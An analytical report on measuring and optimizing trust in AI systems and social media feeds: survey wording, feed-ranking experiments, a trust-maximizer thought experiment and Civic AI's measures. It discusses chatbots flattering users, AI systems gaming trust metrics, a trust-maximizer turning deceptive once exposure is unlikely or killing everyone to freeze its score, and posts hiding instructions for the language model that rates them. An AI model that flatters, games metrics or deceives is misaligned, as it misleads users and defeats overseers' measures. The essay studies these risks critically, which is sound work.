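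The index's claim that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives also depends on the wording. CIP's *Democracy and AI* describes the 58% as people who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. Someone might agree because they think AI is clever, or because they think their councillor is corrupt. Chatbots could likewise rise a place in the Global Pulse ranking because people had lost faith in priests or politicians, even if nobody's opinion of chatbots had changed.

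The polling company Morning Consult measures trust in AI mainly by asking how far people trust each AI brand to do the right thing (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). If people distinguish between chatbots and their makers as sharply as CIP found, asking about a brand could give a much lower figure than asking about its chatbot. A developer could choose whichever question made its system look better.

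These questions don't measure whether the chatbots deserve the trust. For societal trust, researchers could compare survey answers with how often people return lost wallets. For chatbots, they might compare how much each one's users trust it with how often it corrects users who are wrong or reports that it has failed to do a task. The Global Pulse tracks how widely people use AI, how much they trust it and what they expect from it, but it doesn't test models.

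Comparing countries would not supply the missing evidence. If people in two countries use the same chatbot and one country trusts it far more, the difference must come from the users, unless the chatbot works much better in one language than in the other. The users might differ, for example, in how much experience they have with AI or how they regard the alternatives.

Flattery is also a reason to doubt that trust in chatbots follows their reliability. Suppose that 45% of a population says it trusts chatbots, and that flattery then raises everyone's trust by a quarter of a standard deviation, as in the live chats. If trust is normally distributed and the effect lasts, the share rises to about 55%, even though the chatbots now give worse advice. CIP also found that 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI and only 4.8% felt less certain. Some of those who felt more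 certain may have learned good reasons for what they already believed. But if chatbots corrected people's mistakes as often as people make them, more than 4.8% would probably have felt less certain.

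## Ranking social media feeds by scales from social science

OpenAI's update went wrong partly because the company trained its model on users' approval. A system that ranks social media posts can instead pursue a social goal by scoring the posts themselves. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turn a scale that social scientists have already tested into instructions for a language model, then rank posts by the model's scores. They call the result a "societal objective function". Experiments with such feeds are the best practical evidence that building a social measure into an AI system can do some good, and one of them raised participants' scores on the generalized-trust question.

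### From a survey scale to a feed

Jia and colleagues began with a scale of anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists had used in a study of 32,059 people. It has eight parts:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
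- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- biased judgement of political facts

The generalized-trust question is one of its items.

Survey items measure people's attitudes, so the researchers had to adapt them to posts. They asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers, and listed features that should raise the rating. For distrust of people in general, the first feature is name-calling or other terms that reduce trust, and the second is emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets 1, a post with one gets 2, and a post with both gets 3. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24, and the posts with the highest totals go to the bottom of the feed.

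Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand, then gave GPT-4 the same rules. On 200 posts they had set aside while refining the instructions, its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with theirs.

To test the effect on readers, the researchers showed 1,380 Democrats and Republicans a mock social media site in March 2023 and asked them to read 60 posts, ranked in one of several ways. A control group saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table compares each group's hostility with that of people whose feed ranked posts by likes, comments and shares.

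| Feed | Difference in hostility towards the other party |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 points |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 points |
| Anti-democratic posts hidden behind a warning | −3.2 points (not significant) |
| Equal mix of left and right | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 points |
| No feed | −8.1 points |

In a second experiment, with 558 people, a feed ranked by GPT-4's scores reduced hostility by 5.5 points, and one ranked by the hand ratings reduced it by 5.9. The language model could therefore replace the human raters with little loss. In both experiments, the effect came mainly from people with weak party loyalties. The first experiment also measured support for undemocratic practices, which none of the feeds changed.

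Showing the newest posts first worked as well as moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom, so this experiment gives a platform little reason to pay for a language model. Readers spent about as long on the reranked feeds as on the feed ranked by popularity, and Stanford HAI, which supported the work, reported this as good news for the industry. But the researchers had asked everyone to read 60 posts, so reading time is weak evidence of what people would do on their own.

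### Tests on people's own feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the method on X in the months before the 2024 American election. *Science* published their work in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed, and the extension moved posts that expressed four or more far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts instead. The study lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

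People who saw 91% fewer of these hostile posts than their control group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who saw 23% more than theirs ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both margins of error extend almost to zero, but the opposite results make chance a less likely explanation. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. They reposted and liked slightly less than the control group. Neither difference was significant, but a platform would want a larger study before concluding that the change does not reduce engagement.

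The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms for $60,000 in prizes. Expert judges helped choose three of them, and the organizers added two more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when 9,386 Americans used the five rankers or an unaltered feed on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025.

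The table gives effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark those significant at the 5% level. The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The experience index covers people's experiences, including whether they had learned something useful or seen something that upset them.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Societal trust | User experience |
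|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing, for example, compassion or curiosity | −0.015 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | +0.097* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.041 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | +0.078 | −0.010 |
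| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources | −0.044* | +0.068 | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | +0.062* | −0.038* |

The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, although this result on its own is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues call the effect similar to the 2.1 degrees found on X. However, the X figure is a change in warmth towards the other party only, while part of the 1.5 degrees seems to come from people cooling towards their own.

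Societal trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point version of the generalized-trust question. If answers are normally distributed, a shift of that size would raise the share of people giving the trusting answer from 50% to about 52.5%. That would be a worthwhile gain across a whole country, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Trust was a secondary outcome, and after a standard correction for testing eight survey outcomes, only the worsening of user experience would remain significant. The survey also asked a lot about the opposing party, so some respondents may have had political opponents in mind when they judged "most people".

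The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Time on Facebook fell by about 7% and on Reddit by about 11%, while time on X rose by about 11%. The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, therefore fits the results on X much better than those on Facebook and Reddit.

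Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if platforms adopt such rankers, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. That is plausible, but platform-wide adoption would also give people a reason to adapt their posts to the ranker.

### Scoring posts and surveying people

These rankers scored posts, and the researchers surveyed people separately to find out whether their attitudes had changed. None of the rankers received the survey answers, so none could learn which stories make people say that most people can be trusted. A rise in survey scores is therefore better evidence than a rise in thumbs-up ratings was for GPT-4o.

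But even with this separation, survey answers are not evidence of conduct. People who see fewer insults may get a more accurate picture of their fellow citizens, or only a more favorable one. Challenging Stereotypes, for example, would not insert posts that its language model classified as conspiratorial or as reflecting "a lack of social trust". That could exclude an accurate warning about a fraud. Under Jia and colleagues' rules, mentioning a mass shooting can help give a post the highest rating for social distance. If hiding such accurate bad news raised trust, researchers using a separate survey would count the rise as a success. They would have to measure conduct too to find out whether it was warranted.

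The protection would also weaken if developers used the survey to choose between rankers. The Challenge's organizers picked the five rankers before they had any results. A platform that instead kept whichever of the five raised trust most would have chosen Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which had an estimated effect of 0.097. But if all five had the same true effect of 0.062, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.10 by chance alone, so there is no good reason to think the winner is better than the others. The choice would also depend on which survey question the platform used, since Diverse Approval came second on trust and last on reducing polarization.

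Repeating an experiment would show whether the winning ranker had won by chance, but not whether it had changed people's survey answers while making their conduct worse. That second danger grows with the number of rankers tested, which cost has kept small so far. The Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that testing one ranker costs about $50,000, so testing 1,000 would cost $50 million, and Stray and colleagues had to screen more than 250,000 people to fill one experiment. A platform could run such tests far more cheaply by putting survey questions in its own users' feeds, as both field experiments did on a small scale. If it tested thousands of variants and kept the one whose users gave the most trusting answers, it would in effect have trained the ranker on the survey, even though each variant used only posts as input.

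### Who decides what counts as hostile

Someone has to choose the scale and translate it into rules, and small choices in the translation can have large political effects. For example, a furious post about a police killing might insult no one and support nothing undemocratic. The written rules of Jia and colleagues would still give it a 2 on five of the eight attitudes for emotion alone. It would get a 3 on a sixth, biased judgement of facts, for taking a side on a controversial issue in an emotional way, bringing its total to at least 15.

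A calm post might propose that a party close polling stations in areas that vote for its opponents. The rules don't specify a rating for supporting an undemocratic practice without emotion or name-calling. Even if GPT-4 gave the post a 3 for that, its total would probably be about 12, so the feed would show it above the angry post.

GPT-4 may have applied these rules more literally than the researchers did. The researchers gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating for support for undemocratic practices, but GPT-4 disagreed with them on more than a quarter of the posts. Jia and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to the rarity of posts showing such support, but it would also arise if GPT-4 had followed the written rule about emotion and the researchers had used their judgement.

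They acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and recommend balancing several values instead of pursuing one, but this leaves open who sets the balance. They argue more convincingly that every feed already favours some values, usually unstated, and that people can inspect and dispute an explicit scale. The flaw in the polling-station example is visible only because they published their instructions, whereas Facebook kept the formula for its 2018 trust survey secret.

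### Changing attitudes without asking

Participants in these experiments had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. Most users of a platform would not have agreed to a system that changes how they feel about their political opponents, and they might not notice the change. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X.

Existing feeds change political attitudes too, so a platform can't defend its current ranking as neutral. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' opinions more conservative.

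It could instead show posts in chronological order, which steers people less and reduced hostility just as much in the first experiment by Jia and colleagues. But large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, cited by Stray and colleagues, found that chronological feeds had no effect on polarization, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties. The case for scoring posts is therefore stronger on real platforms than it looked on the mock site.

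### Posts written for the scorer

People posting during these experiments had no reason to tailor their posts to the ranker, because only a few thousand readers were using it. If a whole platform adopted such a ranker, politicians and journalists would soon learn what it ranked highly. Stray and colleagues hope these writers would then post more constructively, and some probably would.

Others would learn to imitate the features that score well. Uprank Bridging gives equal weight to reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. A swindler who befriends lonely people online could do well on most of these. Scorers can also reward the wrong feature. A classifier for "nuance" had done well in earlier tests, but the team dropped it after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. If they had kept it, people could have gained readers by padding their comments.

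Jia and colleagues warn of a cruder attack, in which a post hides instructions to the language model that rates it. They recommend safeguards and close monitoring. A platform can also revise its scorer when writers find a weakness, but each revision would change what the score means and make it harder to tell whether posts had become less hostile over the years.

### Fewer quarrels and less contact

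A feed can also reduce hostility by keeping opponents apart. In an interview about AI and care (Huang and Tang, 2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, recalls that some people responded to polarizing feeds by measuring how much users insulted one another and ranking posts to reduce it. The feeds then showed people only views like their own. Tang says this made fighting less visible but left society more fractured.

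Suppose 40 of every 100 posts in a feed come from the other party and a tenth of those start a quarrel, which makes four quarrels. A platform could halve that number by making those posts half as likely to start a quarrel, or by showing only 20 of them. A system trained only to minimize quarrels would get a perfect score by showing no posts from the other party.

Tang names no platform and gives no figures, so this is an anecdote and doesn't show how often it happens. But the first experiment by Jia and colleagues gives some reason to take it seriously, because the people who had seen no feed were the least hostile. The Challenge's rankers are less likely to separate people, because they score what a post says and not which party its author supports. Diverse Approval even chose posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Still, people's feelings towards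 the other party improved without any detectable change in their empathy with it, as one would expect if they were seeing less hostility but not getting to know their opponents better.

A platform could check for separation by counting how often people reply to posts from the other party. But if the platform started to reward those replies, the easiest way to get more of them would be to start quarrels. This example supports Tang's doubt that developers can keep up by changing one metric at a time.

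## Proposals to make trust an AI system's goal or test of success

The feed experiments used trust surveys only to check results. Other proposals would make trust, or something close to it, an AI system's goal or the test of its success.

### Rewarding an AI system for long-term trust

One proposal is a thought experiment about a "trust-maximizer", an advanced AI system whose only goal is to maximize the total trust that adults place in it over time. This is trust in AI rather than societal trust. The idea's proponents argue that honesty might be such a system's best strategy, because trust takes a long time to earn and a single exposed lie can destroy it.

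Proponents of making trust an AI system's goal argue that people often deceive one another because they need trust only for a while. A swindler needs it until the money arrives and a politician until the election is over, so neither loses much if the truth comes out later. A system that valued trust for its own sake would always have a reason to keep it.

Whether honesty wins depends on the discount factor $\delta$, the weight the system gives to next year's trust compared with this year's. Suppose honesty earns a trust score of $h$ every year, while deception earns a higher score $d$ until somebody exposes it. The chance of exposure is $q$ each year, and afterwards the score stays at $r$. Another year of lying gains $d-h$ but risks losing $h-r$ in every later year, so honesty is better when

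$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,q\,(h-r) > d-h$$

The table assumes that honesty earns 60 points and deception 80.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Score after exposure | Honesty is better if $\delta$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.98 |
| 0% | 10 | Never better |

A patient system therefore has more reason to be honest, but the proponents also worry about too much patience. A system that gave future generations full weight might imprison everyone alive to prevent a war, expecting their descendants to be grateful. The proponents would discount the future somewhat to avoid this, but they don't suggest a rate.

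Critics replied that exposed lies often do leaders little harm, as in the table's third row. Supporters who learn that a favourite politician has lied tend to keep supporting him. The proponents answered that these supporters know he lies and trust him only to serve their interests. That may be true, but the objection still holds, because an AI system could then earn the same loyalty while lying.

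A more serious objection is that the chance of deception being exposed can change. A system that became very good at deception, or gained control of the survey, could bring that chance close to zero. Until then it would have behaved just like an honest system, so years of good conduct would not show what it would do next. The proponents concede that they can't rule out such a switch to deception.

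One critic imagined a system that earned high trust and then killed everyone before they could change their minds, freezing the score at its peak. The proponents replied that the goal is the sum of trust over time, which stops growing once nobody is left to trust the system. But the critic worried that an imperfect system might settle on a bad strategy before finding the best one, and the proponents agreed that this could happen.

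They suggest making gaming harder by rewarding several indicators at once, such as survey answers, how often people use the system and whether they follow its recommendations. This would help against a system that bribed people to give trusting answers but changed nothing else. It would help less against flattery, which raised both people's trust and their willingness to come back in the chatbot experiments.

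The proponents admit that they left out the hard part, which is defining trust to exclude trust won by deception or pressure. This is a large gap because if developers could reliably tell honest persuasion from deceit, they could reward honesty directly and would have much less need to reward trust.

### Managing algorithms by community well-being

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposes that companies add established measures of community well-being to the numerical targets managers already set for their teams and to the numbers engineers already give algorithms to maximize. The OECD's Better Life Index, for example, covers homicide rates, voter turnout, life satisfaction and the quality of people's support networks. Societal trust would fit easily into such a list.

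A company would first decide which community it wants to help. The community may include people who don't use its product, such as the residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with traffic. The company would work with that community to choose a measure, judge the product team by it and, where possible, build it into the algorithm. It would then check how people had been affected and revise the measure if it was causing harm or no longer fitted the circumstances. Stray wants companies to do this openly, so that communities can take part and hold them to account.

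His main examples are Facebook and YouTube. In January 2018, the month Facebook announced its survey of news sources, Zuckerberg told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions". Research had suggested that people benefit from talking to friends on social media but may feel worse after scrolling passively. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, and its feed began to favour posts that a model predicted would start meaningful interactions. The company estimated that related changes to its video recommendations had reduced time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

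YouTube had spent years trying to increase the time people spent watching. Its engineers looked for changes that would increase it by as little as 0.2%, and in 2016 they found around 150 of them. In 2015 the company also began asking viewers whether they were satisfied with its recommendations, after learning that people who watched for longer were not always having a good experience.

These cases show that large companies will sometimes give up engagement for another goal, at least for a while, but not that anyone's well-being improved. Stray notes that neither company reported consulting the people it meant to help or published the effects on them. Both also measured individual experiences, and good individual experiences don't necessarily make a healthy community. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* adds that the "Facebook Files", reports published three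 years after Zuckerberg's announcement, showed that many aspects of social media still harmed users. But without a comparison group, the reports can't show whether Facebook's new measure had made things better or worse.

Stray expects people to game any measure that becomes a target, and his main remedy is to keep monitoring the measures and changing them. That is sensible, but small gains can add up between revisions. If each of YouTube's 150 advances had added 0.2% to watch time, the total would have risen by about 35% in a year. A company that optimized a trust score at that pace and reviewed it annually could cause harm for a year before noticing a flaw in the score.

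It can also be hard to know when to review a measure. When YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, watch time in the affected group was down by half a percent after three weeks. A manager who judged the change then would have reversed it, but after three months watch time was higher than before the change.

A company needs evidence other than the measure itself to tell whether the measure has gone wrong. Stray gives the example of falling polarization, which may only mean that minority voices have gone silent. Measured trust could similarly rise if people who had been complaining about fraud gave up. A company that looked only at the trust score would see no reason to revise the measure.

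### Trust after a failure

Audrey Tang and Caroline Green try to include this other evidence in their measures. The University of Oxford's *Civic AI* project, which they have presented together, draws on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy concerned with how people meet one another's needs. The project favours small AI systems that each serve one neighbourhood, school or city, and that the community can inspect and shut down.

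Two of the project's six headline measures directly concern trust. For "trust-under-loss", people whom a system has harmed report whether they found it more or less trustworthy after an attempted repair. Unlike satisfied customers asked for a rating, these respondents have a recent reason to be angry.

Civic AI gives the example of a chatbot that handles claims for flood relief. Speakers of one language complain that the bot has mistranslated the rules on proof. Their community partners write a translation test, and when the bot fails it, the city pauses the bot. Uncertain translations then go to bilingual staff instead of leading to automatic refusals, and one claimant receives a new decision with an explanation of what changed. The test stays in use to catch the same fault in later versions.

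Civic AI pairs the trust answers with records of how quickly the operator settled appeals, how many repairs it completed and how many harms recurred within 90 days. A city might, for example, require at least 55% on trust-under-loss, at least 90% of repairs completed and no more than 10% of harms recurring.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-under-loss | 80% | 60% |
| Repairs completed | 50% | 95% |
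| Harms recurring within 90 days | 30% | 5% |

System A would score higher than System B if only survey answers about trust counted, perhaps because it apologizes charmingly. An apology can change how people feel about a failure without preventing the next one. Only System B meets all three requirements.

The records have weaknesses too. An operator might classify a repeated harm as a new one, or mark a repair as complete when the claimant disagrees. An operator might also score well on trust-under-loss by making small mistakes that are easy to fix. The recurrence record would show a repeated mistake but not a series of different ones.

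The score also depends on who is surveyed. Civic AI describes surveying people who appealed. If a system harms 100 people, 20 appeal and 16 of those are pleased with the repair, it scores 80%, even though the 80 people who didn't appeal were never asked. This is the same problem as eBay's silent buyers, and a city could reduce it by surveying a random sample of everyone affected.

Even a real recovery of trust would not prove that an institution treats people well. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model how public trust in government AI and public controversy affect each other. In their model, whether trust recovers from a shock depends on how strongly people react, how long they remember and how much one controversy feeds the next, but not on how high trust was to begin with. A distrusted system can therefore be more stable than a highly trusted one.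 The model doesn't measure actual fairness, and they warn against treating stability as evidence of it.

### Agreement between groups

The project's other trust-related measure, the "bridge index", tracks whether people from different groups take part in shared decisions and endorse the same proposals. In Civic AI's flood example, a weekly index would show whether renters and homeowners jointly support more remedies than they did at the start. Unlike most network indicators, the index counts agreement on particular decisions rather than ties between people.

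*⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes how software can find such agreement. The software uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces people's many answers to a few main lines of disagreement, and then highlights ideas that appeal to people on both sides of a line. A proposal that 90% of renters and 10% of homeowners support would do badly, while one with 60% support in both groups would do well.

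Civic AI argues that trust-under-loss and cross-group endorsement are "incredibly hard to fake", because a high score requires approval from people with reason to be hostile. This is an advantage over a simple average, which a system can raise just by pleasing its supporters more. But a system can also persuade or flatter hostile people, and fake respondents can pose as opponents. Two groups can also agree at the expense of a third, as when renters and homeowners both want a shelter for migrants built somewhere else. Another of the project's measures is meant to detect affected groups missing from the record, but it would help here only if someone had thought to include the migrants among those affected.

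The project's best-known practical example is Taiwan's response to scam advertisements that used AI to impersonate people. According to Civic AI, a representative group of 447 citizens deliberated on the problem. Tang (2026) reports that 85% endorsed the main recommendations, that the rest could live with them, and that impersonation scam ads fell by 94% within a year. Tang credits this to giving people a voice rather than to a better filter.

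The deliberation may well have made strict rules acceptable, but the rules probably caused much of the reduction in scam ads. Taiwan made advertisers on social media verify their identity and made platforms share liability for scams. Civic AI also cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta had rerouted scam ads to nearby places without the same rules. A count of scam ads in Taiwan would therefore overstate the reduction in harm across the region.

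### Whether a threshold stops the gaming

Civic AI says its measures are for "sufficiency, not maximisation". Each community sets a level of trust that it considers good enough, and a system comfortably above that level has no reason to game the measure for a higher score. A system below it still does, and would persuade people to trust it instead of fixing the problems behind their distrust if persuasion were easier.

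A system that only had to reach a threshold of trust would stop raising the score sooner. In the selection model's worst case, the best of 1,000 actions raised the trust score by 8.6 units and lowered trustworthiness by 0.6. An action that raised the score by only 2 units would lower trustworthiness by about 0.14 on average. The threshold reduces the damage, but the higher score still doesn't reflect greater trustworthiness. A threshold can also keep trust from rising so high that too few customers check on sellers to stop them from cheating.

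Random error in the survey weakens this protection. Suppose the threshold is 55% and the city surveys 100 people. A system whose true score is 60% would fail about 15% of the time by chance. To cut that risk to 1%, it would need a true score of about 66%. A system instructed to make sure it passes would therefore keep raising its score well past the threshold.

Competition could remove the protection that a threshold provides. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that competitive pressure affects a measure much as optimization does in AI. Under Civic AI, measures would be public and governments would use their buying power to favour civic systems. If a city chooses between two passing suppliers by trust score, both have a reason to maximize their scores, whatever the official threshold is. The city could avoid this by treating all passing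 systems as equal on trust and choosing between them on other grounds, such as price.

### A simulated institution with a quota

Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, simulated what happens when an institution learns by trial and error how to serve people who may stop trusting it. An organization distributes something like solar panels among 15 households over 25 rounds. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses how good a service to offer each household, which accepts with a probability equal to its trust in the organization. The organization's reward is roughly

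$$U = (1-c)\times\text{service} + c\times\text{savings}$$

where $c$ is how much it cares about saving resources. Trust isn't part of the reward. It matters to the organization only because distrustful households refuse the service.

After each round, a household's new trust is the average of its old trust and its latest experience. That experience depends 80% on the service it has received ($u$) and 20% on how equally it and its neighbours have fared ($f$):

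$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,\tau_{\text{old}} + 0.5\,(0.8u + 0.2f)$$

Isolated households tended to stay more trusting even when the organization served them badly, because they had no neighbours to compare themselves with. By this formula, a household that receives nothing settles at a trust of 0.2 if it is isolated and 0.1 if it has one neighbour who gets something. The formula is an assumption, but it suggests that a system could raise trust by making it harder for people to compare how it treats them.

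When savings had at least three quarters of the weight, the algorithm learned to offer everyone almost nothing, and the organization scored well while trust fell. Balepur and colleagues warn that an institution could deliberately harm a community and still succeed by its own metric.

The organization did not reliably behave better when it knew how much each household trusted it. When service and savings had equal weight and initial trust was low, this knowledge raised the organization's reward without making the distribution fairer or increasing trust. The researchers suspect that the algorithm used the knowledge to skip distrustful households. A version that had to estimate trust from which households accepted the service was usually fairer and gained more trust, but the organization's reward was lower.

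Balepur and colleagues then tested a threshold by having an outside authority penalize the organization whenever it served fewer than half the households. The results show how much can depend on what the organization wants. When savings had half or a quarter of the weight, the quota made the distribution fairer and raised trust. The study is a small simulation, and its quota applied to services rather than answers about trust, so it is only indirect evidence about Civic AI's thresholds.

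When savings mattered most, the quota lowered both fairness and average trust. The organization served some households to reduce the penalty, but it did so unevenly. The design of the penalty may have encouraged this. The penalty was 0.5 points of reward for serving nobody and 0.3 for serving 40% of households, so the organization could gain by serving a few more people without ever meeting the quota. A household also counted as served once it received more than a minimal amount, so the organization could have met the quota in full with very poor service.
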